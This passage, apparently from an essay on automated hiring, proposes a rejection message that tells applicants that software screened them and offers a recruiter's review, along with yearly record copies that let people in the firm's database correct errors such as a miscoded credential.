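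A rejection message might read, "Software compared your application with the requirements below, and no recruiter has read it. If you meet the requirements, reply by Thursday and a recruiter will read your résumé before we fill the job." People in the database who never applied won't get a rejection message, but the firm can send them a yearly copy of the record it searches and ask them to correct it. The school psychologist whose credential was recorded incorrectly could then fix the mistake herself.
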